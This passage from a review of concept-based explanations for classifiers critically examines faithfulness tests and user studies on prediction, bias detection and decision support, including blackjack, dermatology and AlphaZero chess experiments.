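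High accuracy on the task doesn't show that the model uses the named concepts, because random concepts can also give high accuracy. On several datasets, models using random concepts were only slightly less accurate than models using the same number of carefully chosen ones. The researchers also prove that a bottleneck may need far fewer random concepts than the layer has units. For example, if the classifier's last step is linear and the activations of a layer with 2,048 units vary along only 50 directions, 50 random concepts are enough to reproduce the output exactly.

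To measure faithfulness directly, they used Elements, the dataset of artificial shapes, with one object per image and 36 classes. An object's shape, colour and pattern determine its class, so the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. The table compares a label predictor that learned from the model's concept values with one that applies this rule to the same values.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Accuracy with learned predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
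|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Examples that look different, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image-text model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was almost perfect in every case because it adapted to whatever the concept values contained. With the correct rule, the model based on Grounding DINO was barely better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy of 85% is misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that rarely detects anything is still right most of the time.

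With the examples that looked different, the concepts were 98% accurate on other examples of the same kind but 77% accurate on the task. A user who tested the concepts only on the probe dataset would have missed this drop. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose training a classifier to distinguish the activations of the probe images from those of the task images, which requires no concept labels for the task. The more easily the classifier can tell them apart, the less well the concepts are likely to carry over. The correlation between this measure and the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a similar test with the bird photographs.

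Wrong labels do little harm if the mistakes are random, because they average out during training. Systematic mistakes don't. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the "boat" concept will learn to detect water. In the researchers' analysis, a linear concept layer still learns the right concept if the label errors are uncorrelated with every activation:

E[(given label − true label) × activation] = 0

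The errors of all three labelling models violated this condition, on both the artificial shapes and the birds. But the strength of the correlation doesn't seem to predict how badly the concepts perform. The correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, whose concepts did worst with the correct rule, though the bottleneck built on it was also trained differently. The artificial shapes are a hard test for models that learned from natural images, so the failures may be less extreme on ordinary photographs.

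### Faithful or readable

A list of five named concepts is easy to read but may leave out most of the calculation. "Yellow" accounted for 4.3% of the school bus score, so five concepts of that size would cover about a fifth of it. FaCT can account for the rest, but its models use 16 to 64 concepts at each location in a layer, which can differ between locations. Far fewer concepts are enough to cover 80% of the positive contributions to a class score.

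Kumar and Ahuja found that using more concepts doesn't always help. Only the two versions of multi-dimensional discovery improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains soon levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The other four methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure.

Multi-dimensional discovery can always give a complete account by including its remainder, but nobody can interpret the remainder. Kumar and Ahuja leave it out of their test because an explanation can't show it to a user.

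Limiting each prediction to about five concepts made De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck models somewhat less accurate, but the shorter lists still described almost everything the label predictor did. In contrast, cutting a post-hoc list to five concepts does not reduce accuracy, because the model still uses everything the list leaves out.

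## Do concepts help people without machine-learning training understand a model?

A short list of concepts can describe a model accurately and still not help the reader. Some researchers test whether explanations help by asking people which one they like. Others ask people to predict the model's output, which measures simulatability, or to identify which properties of an image the model relies on. The results can differ, because someone may like an explanation of a bird classifier that mentions beaks and wings but be unable to predict how the model will classify the next photograph. None of these tests measures whether people make better decisions with a model's help.

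Most models used in the experiments with people are small classifiers with designs from the 2010s, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

### Which explanations people like

The 20 bird-app users interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* in the summer of 2022 saw four mock-up explanations. One was a heatmap, which many of them dismissed. Another showed similar photographs from the training data, and a third listed concepts with a number for each. The last matched parts of the user's photograph to prototypes, which are parts of other photographs of the species.

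Participants mostly liked the concepts, because birders teach each other in the same terms. They also saw that the concepts could help them catch mistakes. One said they wouldn't believe an identification based on red feathers if the bird had none. But some found concepts such as "long beak" too general and wanted birding terms such as "wingbar". Seven asked for clearer numbers, including one who wondered whether 1.7 was good. Four found the whole format overwhelming or unattractive, and three of those four knew little about AI.

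Fourteen participants liked prototypes best, including six of the seven who knew little about AI. Prototypes show where each feature is and don't depend on the reader knowing the right words.

The mock-ups didn't come from the app's real model, so the interviews can only show which format people like. Two participants, who both already knew something about AI, asked whether the app really reasoned the way the concept list suggested. A reader without that background may assume that it does.

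In a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, people preferred examples to the alternatives, which were saliency-type explanations (heatmaps), according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the interviews, because people could still like concepts better than either.

### Predicting the model's output

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of explanations that doesn't depend on which ones people like. The paper covers six kinds of saliency map and no concept-based explanations, but later researchers used the same design to test them.

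The 1,150 participants were paid online workers. They studied five images, each with the model's prediction and a map, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. They did this three times with different images. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions unrelated to the model. The usefulness of an explanation is the accuracy of the people who trained with it divided by the accuracy of those who trained without one.

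In one task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half the pictures shown, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals. Without maps, they predicted the classifier's output correctly 61.6% of the time on average. With GradCAM, they reached 82.5%, which gives a usefulness of 1.34. The control maps scored 0.95, so merely having a map to look at didn't help.

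Maps also helped with leaves from two plant families, where the best method raised accuracy from 75.2% to 84.8%. But no method significantly helped people predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes and red foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show people where to look but not what to look for. This limitation matters more when the highlighted parts of two classes look alike. Methods that scored well on a standard deletion test of faithfulness were not more useful to people, so poor faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure.

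Concepts should be able to show what a model responds to in an image, which heatmaps don't show. Fel and colleagues ran the same test on CRAFT, including a version that showed people the concepts without heatmaps. *VisionLogic* (2025), which introduces another discovery method, compared its concepts with those of ACE and CRAFT. It kept the husky and fox tasks but replaced the leaf task with one on otters and beavers. People predicted the model better with the new concepts in all three tasks, but the advantage over both older methods was statistically significant only in the husky and otter tasks, and the fox task remained difficult. The comparison also doesn't show whether discovered concepts work better than a saliency map or a set of example images.

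### Named concepts against example images

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts with examples directly. Their 125 participants, also paid online workers, rated their machine-learning experience at an average of 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Each participant saw ten photographs and had to work out which of four scenes a classifier had recognised in each.

In three of the four groups, participants looked at a photograph and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see. Every concept had a positive or negative weight for each scene, and the computer added up the weights of the ticked concepts. In one of the researchers' explanations for "bedroom", a bed adds 4.2 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. A photograph with both would get 2.9 from these two concepts, but −1.3 if the participant overlooked the bed. The fourth group saw ten example images for each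 scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Random guessing would give 25% in the third column. For the concept groups, that column shows how often the scene with the highest total from the participants' ticks matched the model's output, rather than how often their own final guesses did.

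The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts leads to the model's output, so a person who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. The 35-point shortfall therefore comes entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts. In everyday use, the explanation itself would sometimes be wrong too.

The difference between 64.8% and 60.0% is too small to show that concepts are better. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 23.9 points for eight concepts and 30.2 for examples. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 31 people, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 4.8 could easily arise by chance. The experiment also can't rule out a moderate advantage for either format.

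### How many concepts are too many

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. They also showed participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation of each length would get right, and asked which length they preferred. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33% of participants), followed by eight (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64.

This limit is reasonable given the time people needed, the concepts they missed and what they preferred, but it doesn't mark a collapse in understanding. Prediction accuracy was almost the same with 8 concepts as with 32, and nobody tried the task with more. The researchers note that developers debugging a model might accept a longer list.

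The task was also harder than reading a typical explanation, because participants had to find the concepts themselves. A bottleneck model supplies the concept values, so a reader only has to check the ones that matter. Even that would be impractical for the label-free model that used an average of 4,238 concepts per prediction.

With discovered concepts, people also have to work out what each one represents. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) showed 58 participants a picture with one concept highlighted and asked them which of five sets of examples matched it. Participants were right 72.1% of the time with the paper's own method, which starts from named attributes such as "yellow beak", compared with 58.5% for ACE, 34.3% for multi-dimensional concept discovery and 20% for guessing. This test measures whether people recognise a concept, which they need to do before they can use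 it to predict anything.

### Large gains with text

Concept-based explanations have helped people predict a text classifier's output much more accurately. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier that discovers 20 concepts and highlights the words belonging to each. During training, a language model tries to summarise each concept, and the classifier adjusts the concepts that are hard to summarise.

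With these explanations, people's accuracy at predicting a classifier's output rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news articles. The beer classifier was right about only 88.5% of reviews, so if the reviews in the experiment were typical, participants must have predicted most of its mistakes too.

However, participants could see the explanation when they answered. If the highlighted words in a mixed review are "flat" and "stale", a participant can guess that the model classified it as negative without learning anything about how it would classify the next review. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the explanations before testing people, so their test measures what people have learned about the model. In the test by Sun and colleagues, an explanation can also raise scores by revealing the answer.

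People's confidence didn't always track their accuracy. With COCKATIEL, an older method that factorises a text model's activations, people correctly predicted the model's output for beer reviews 96.7% of the time, but their average confidence rating fell from 4.52 to 4.13. A study that measured only confidence would have made the explanation look harmful.

### Finding out what a model relies on

People often want an explanation to reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether explanations do this, using pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The researchers made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, so a network trained on the pictures learned to use them. Background and posture were unrelated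 to the type.

Participants saw one of three displays:

- The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy.
- Another showed counterfactuals, pictures that change gradually until the network's answer changes.
- The concept display had rows of pictures with highlighted regions. These concepts came from factorising the network's activations and had no names.

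Participants then judged whether each of five properties mattered to the network. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers analysed the answers of 192 of the 240 participants, after excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

| Property | Did the network use it? | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
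| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concepts misled people. More than four in five participants who saw them thought the background mattered, and more than half thought the legs didn't. The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped people notice the colour.

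Participants' comments suggest that the concepts failed because highlighting the animal can't separate colour, shape and posture, which all occupy the same pixels. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The chosen concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). Before the experiment, Sixt and colleagues predicted that the concepts would do worse than the grid, because they knew the display couldn't separate overlapping properties.

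The answer key is also not entirely clear-cut. Changing the block shape reversed 3.9% of the network's predictions, while bending the animal, one aspect of posture, reversed 3.6%. The researchers counted only shape as relevant because its effect had a consistent direction. But this ambiguity can't explain the concept group's result, since the other two groups did much better with the same answer key.

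The experiment is strong evidence against using unnamed highlighted regions to find this kind of bias. It has less bearing on named concepts, because a list that gave "blue animal" a positive weight for Peeky would have identified the colour directly, if someone had thought to include that concept.

Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2022 that post-hoc explanations may not help users detect a misleading correlation they don't already know about. TCAV has this weakness because it tests only the concepts that a user supplies.

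### Seeing a bias without minding it

When an explanation exposes a bias, the reader still has to recognise it as a fault. In Müller and Klausing (2026), *When more precision is worse*, 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each decision, participants saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared a feature, such as a person close to the tracks or the same background, that feature had probably influenced the decision.

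An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether the AI would recognise danger elsewhere.

Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks matched the original in all the pictures and 48.5 when it varied. Participants also preferred pictures that matched the original in the direction the person faced and in what the person was doing. These preferences make sense because all three features are relevant to danger. Matching the background made no significant difference, with average ratings of 55.0 when it matched and 53.6 when it varied.

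Of the 59 participants, 40 had no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred pictures that all had the same background, and five preferred pictures in which it varied. When the distance varied, participants as a group rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same, possibly because they took any consistency as a good sign.

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, so we can't tell who failed to notice the repeated background and who noticed but didn't care. Müller and Klausing also used pictures from a single railway test site, where the background may not have looked important. But Sixt and colleagues saw something similar in their pilot studies, where people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

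Müller and Klausing cite Colin and colleagues among the evidence that concept-based explanations can help people find biases. But the experiment by Colin and colleagues tested only saliency maps, and the bias it used was unusually easy to see because snow and grass fill their own region of the image.

### Language models in place of people

The cost of experiments with people limits how many methods researchers can compare. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explanation method on one task at about $50. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and tested 24,560 combinations of methods and settings for about $7.

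The language model, called the simulator, has to predict the outputs of a text classifier. One such classifier infers people's professions from short biographies. The simulator reads a description of the task, the concepts that matter for each profession, and the words that activate each concept most. In most versions, it also receives example biographies with the classifier's outputs. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new biographies, which come without explanations.

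Non-negative factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, ranked first overall. Two other ways of factorising the activations ranked below giving no explanation. Two other language models, both versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, produced similar rankings. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

The explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini did about as well without explanations as with them.

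In September 2026, some of the same researchers examined why in a follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They reproduced the broad ranking, then tested simulators given only the task description and the class names. The classifier had labelled half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulators matched it more than 70% of the time, which requires reproducing at least 40% of its mistakes. Presumably, many of those texts were ambiguous enough to mislead both models in the same way.

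An explanation is of little use to a simulator that can do this. Explanations produced only small gains with three of the four language models tested, and they didn't help with the fourth. The quality of the concepts also made surprisingly little difference. To explain "dentist" in one set of biographies, one method produced words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another produced "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

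Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then do well just by revealing them. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented an explanation that uses the classes themselves as concepts, so it explains the prediction "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. It still beat every real method, because it reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon", and the simulator can then classify the texts itself.

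The explanations helped simulators most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own judgment is less reliable. But a high score in this kind of test doesn't show that an explanation would help a person understand the model. Like a simulator, a person who recognises a surgeon's biography can guess the classifier's output without reading the explanation.

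### Why the results differ

The experiments with people differ in so many ways that their results aren't directly comparable. The table shows the experiments that measured prediction or bias-finding with concepts and reported how the concepts compared with an alternative.

| Study | Form of the concepts | Compared with | Explanation visible when answering | Result for the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
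| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Named, with weights | Example images | Yes | No clear difference |
| Sun and colleagues | Highlighted words | No explanation | Yes | Much better |
| Sixt and colleagues | Unnamed highlighted regions | Sorted grid of pictures | Yes | Much worse |
| *VisionLogic* | Newly discovered concepts | Concepts from older methods | No | Significantly better in two of three tasks |

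The studies' different baselines probably explain much of their disagreement. The large gain with text was over no explanation, whereas Sixt and colleagues compared concepts with a grid that already showed how the network responded to 50 pictures. People can learn a lot from seeing many inputs next to the model's outputs, and concepts have to add something to that. None of these studies found a clear advantage for concepts over a good set of examples.

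Whether highlighting helps also depends on what the model relies on. Highlighting can separate snow from a wolf, but it can't separate an animal's colour from its shape. Highlighted text is easier still to understand, because a word like "stale" already has a meaning, whereas a patch of an image needs interpretation. These differences could explain why highlighting worked so well for beer reviews and so badly for the block animals, though the two experiments also asked people different questions.

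Differences between participants seem less important. Sixt and colleagues recruited people with academic degrees, showed them three tutorial videos and paid them a bonus for each correct answer, but their concept group still had the worst result of all.

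## Do concept explanations lead people to better decisions?

Someone who can predict a model's output may still use it poorly. To make good decisions with a model, a person has to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance and notes that researchers often judge explanations by whether they encourage it.

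Suppose each photograph has two possible labels and the model is right about 80% of them. If a person follows a share a of its correct predictions and overrules a share b of its wrong ones, the person's accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2b

If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who always follows it is also right 80% of the time. Someone who follows 90% of its correct predictions and overrules 50% of its wrong ones is right 82% of the time. Because correct predictions are four times as common as wrong ones, raising the share of correct predictions that people follow by 4 percentage points helps as much as raising the share of wrong ones they overrule by 16. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive can therefore improve average accuracy even if people get worse at catching mistakes.

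### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on this question with bottleneck models. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

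The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the predicted label, and the third saw the label and the concepts the model had detected. The fourth could edit those concepts and watch the prediction change. The table shows how often participants were right. We calculated the approximate values from the other figures.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
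|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. Bogani and colleagues adjusted their p values for multiple comparisons, so these results are more reliable than most in this field.

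The sparrow results show why average accuracy isn't enough to judge reliance. All three kinds of help raised accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with help seem to have done worse than those without, although the differences were not statistically significant. With the emails, concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Participants probably knew enough about phishing to judge whether the concepts supported the prediction, but few would have known which sparrow has a striped chest.

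About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others mostly edited concepts that the model had got wrong. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of those concepts and 5% of the ones the model had got right. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who made no edits, the sparrow group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

This is the main evidence that editing concepts can be better than seeing only a prediction, and it is weak. Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but people who choose to use an optional tool may be more careful than those who don't, and nobody removed the less careful people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference with the emails. This suggests that self-selection isn't the whole explanation, but careful people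 may have had more to gain with the sparrows, whose concepts are easier to check.

Editing may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. People who used the editing feature agreed less than the label-only group that the system performs better than a novice. The model got about 80% of the items right, while people without help got about 73 to 76% right, so the lower ratings were less accurate.

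### Mushrooms and wild bees

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer and colleagues (2024) compared concepts with saliency maps and similar example images by having 501 people judge mushrooms with the help of an AI system. The example images improved decisions the most, which agrees with the experiments on predicting a model's output, which found no clear advantage for concepts over a good set of examples. But the effects varied from one mushroom to another, so an experiment with a few hand-picked items could favour almost any format.

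Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) combined concepts with pictures in *CoProNN*. An insect expert chose simple concepts to tell five species of wild bee apart, such as "fuzzy orange" and "smooth shiny dark brown". An image generator produced pictures of each concept. To explain a prediction, the method finds the generated pictures whose activations are closest to those of the photograph and reports the concepts they represent.

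Participants each classified ten photographs, eight of which the model had labelled correctly. The 34 people who saw explanations got 8.24 right on average, and the 41 who saw only the predictions got 8.05. People with explanations accepted 23.5% of the wrong predictions, while the others accepted 29.3%.

Chiaburu and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the explanations help people spot wrong predictions. Individual scores varied so much that the standard error of the difference in correct answers is about 0.34, almost twice the difference itself. The difference in accepted mistakes is also smaller than its standard error. Both groups did about as well as someone who accepted every prediction, who would have given eight correct answers. The researchers also excluded people with fewer than four correct answers, which is risky when the number of correct answers is the outcome.

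### Blackjack with an adviser

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people a bottleneck model that suggested moves in blackjack, a card game in which players try to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. The model's concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played one game alone and 14 with the model. The researchers scored their moves against a standard strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect the results.

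There were eight groups of 13 participants. Four groups had an accurate model, and the other four had one trained on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens. The table shows the share of moves that matched the guide. For the groups that could edit concepts, it lists the people who did so separately from those who didn't.

| What participants saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
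| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, not edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, not edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |

Showing concepts raised accuracy compared with showing the suggested move alone, with a one-tailed p value of 0.042. This test counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the value to 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05. Furby and colleagues also report about ten p values without correcting for multiple comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

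Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with understanding the model. A concept such as the player's total is information the player needs anyway. Players who see the total don't have to add it up themselves, which could prevent mistakes even if they ignore the suggested move.

Only 23 of the 52 people who could edit concepts did so. They were not significantly more accurate than those who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195), or than everyone in the groups without editing (p = 0.27). In the paper's table, people who edited did slightly worse overall, at 83.3% against 84.7%, but the text describes a trend in their favour. The labels on these two figures seem to be swapped, because the results for the separate groups match the text.

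The researchers classified 160 of the 243 edits as explorations, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept several times, rather than simple corrections like those simulated in earlier experiments. With the accurate model, 73 of 84 edits were explorations, and the suggested moves mostly got worse after editing, unsurprisingly, since almost all of that model's concept values were already right. With the less accurate model, editing left the suggestions as good as before or improved them.

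The paper also makes the participants look more distrustful than they were. It compares how often they agreed with the model, 77.3% on average, with model accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the accuracies of the concepts. The suggested moves were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. People with the less accurate model agreed with it 74.6% of the time, which is close to how often it was right, though they did not necessarily agree with the moves it got right. Someone with the more accurate model could have beaten every group in the table by accepting all its suggestions.

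### People with dermatology training

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The bottleneck model classified seven of the ten correctly. All participants could edit its 22 concepts, and one of two groups also saw saliency maps.

On average, the participants diagnosed 78.3% of the images correctly, more than the model did. The group with saliency maps reached 81.7% and the other group 75.0%, but with so few people this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The seven participants who edited concepts were about as accurate (78.6%) as the five who didn't (78.0%).

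The participants' diagnoses matched the model's original predictions 77.5% of the time. Combined with their accuracy, this means they agreed with about 90% of its correct predictions and about half of its wrong ones. We can't tell how much of that agreement came from trusting the model, because nobody diagnosed the images without it. The images the model misclassified may also have been difficult for people.

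Participants agreed with the original prediction 65.6% of the time on images where they edited a concept, compared with 81.8% on the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped people adjust their trust. Doubt could also have prompted the editing, since a doctor who already doubts a prediction has more reason to examine its concepts.

### Concepts that people can't interpret

A concept explains something only to a person who knows what it means. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people lack that knowledge. They asked 280 people, most with no experience of skin cancer, to decide whether skin lesions were malignant or benign with the help of a post-hoc bottleneck model. The model's concepts were medical features such as "blue-whitish veil" and "streaks", and participants could open an overview with a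 picture of each.

Participants judged each of 14 images alone, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers counted how often people switched answers when they were wrong and the model was right, and how often they kept their original answer when they were right and the model was wrong.

One of the five groups saw only the prediction, and another saw each concept marked as strong or moderate evidence. A third read a sentence about what each concept indicates, for example that a certain type of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy. The last two groups read the same sentences with analogies, which one group saw automatically and the other saw on request. One analogy compared the streaks to a beak, which is a definite sign of a bird.

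| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Switched when the model was right | Kept their answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts marked as evidence | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| Sentences about the concepts | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| Sentences with analogies | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Analogies on request | 63% | 58% | 43% |

Final accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The sentences without analogies made people significantly more willing to accept correct advice. He and colleagues warn that these sentences may also have encouraged people to accept wrong advice, because those who saw them often gave up correct answers. But the group that saw only predictions did so slightly more often, and the differences in the last column were not statistically significant.

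All five groups did worse than the model, which was right about ten of the 14 images, or 71.4%. Averaged across images, the advice raised people's accuracy from 56% to 80% when the model was right and lowered it from 40% to 22% when the model was wrong.

Of the participants who saw explanations, 61.8% found them helpful. Among those who didn't, the most common reason was that they lacked the knowledge to interpret them. Finding the explanations helpful was linked only to trusting the system more, and not significantly to how people used its advice. Participants who saw explanations also reported more mental effort and took longer, averaging 548 to 658 seconds on the task, compared with 462 seconds for those who saw only predictions.

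He and colleagues had expected the analogies to supply the missing knowledge by comparing medical concepts to everyday ones. They chose 37 that earlier participants had written and that had passed a quality check, but many people couldn't connect them to the medical concepts or thought they made no sense. One complained that an analogy was "essentially saying water is wet". Among people who could ask for the analogies, 51.6% found them helpful, compared with 24.5% of those who always saw them.

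The analogies probably addressed the wrong problem. To notice that the model has made a mistake, a person must recognise streaks in a photograph, and the beak comparison doesn't help with that. It explains how strongly streaks indicate cancer, which is already clear from the sentence before it. People who saw analogies also didn't learn more about which concepts indicate malignant or benign lesions.

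The experiment may understate how well concepts could work in practice. He and colleagues replaced words such as "irregular" in the concept names with neutral labels such as "type 1", because the original words would have hinted at the diagnosis. Real explanations could keep those hints, but people might then follow them without looking at the image.

### How large a benefit could the experiments have missed?

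There is good evidence that non-experts make better decisions when given a prediction with simple, visible concepts than when given no help. The evidence that adding concepts helps more than the prediction alone is much weaker. Of the experiments with emails, sparrows, bees, skin lesions and blackjack, only the blackjack experiment reported a significant gain in overall accuracy for complete groups from adding concepts.

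A small benefit is still possible. In the sparrow experiment, each group made about 860 decisions. With accuracies near 80%, the standard error of a difference between two groups is at least two percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of three points. Gains of this size are plausible, since *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language, rather than concepts, improved decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. Experiments with a dozen people per group have almost no chance of detecting such effects reliably.

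In the skin-lesion experiment and with the accurate blackjack model, people would also have done better by always following the model than by using any of the explanations. In such cases, an explanation is worth the extra time only if it helps people identify which predictions to reject. None of these experiments shows that concepts do this consistently.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Concept-based explanations can also help people learn to make decisions on their own. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Das and colleagues in which people played two games without help, then with concept-based explanations, and then without help again. Their play improved, but each group had only 15 people.

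Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with some of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers wanted to find concepts it uses that people don't yet know.

They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it considered worse. For each concept, they looked for a vector v that satisfies:

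v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the better and worse sequences. The search favoured vectors with few non-zero entries. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because they could describe those concepts as well with activations from human games as with activations from AlphaZero's own games.

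Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they solved about four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved four different puzzles. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

The four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Each of them improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

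The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from the 13 changes gives at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept because it had few participants.

These results are hard to compare with those for laypeople. In the skin-lesion experiment, participants received names for features that many couldn't interpret. The grandmasters received unnamed examples, but they knew enough about chess to look for the idea behind them. The grandmasters also solved the final puzzles without AlphaZero's help, so their experiment measured what they had learned rather than how much they relied on AlphaZero.

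The grandmasters may simply have started to look for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, without learning the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have settled the question. The researchers made that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from positions that shared a concept than from random ones, but not with the grandmasters.
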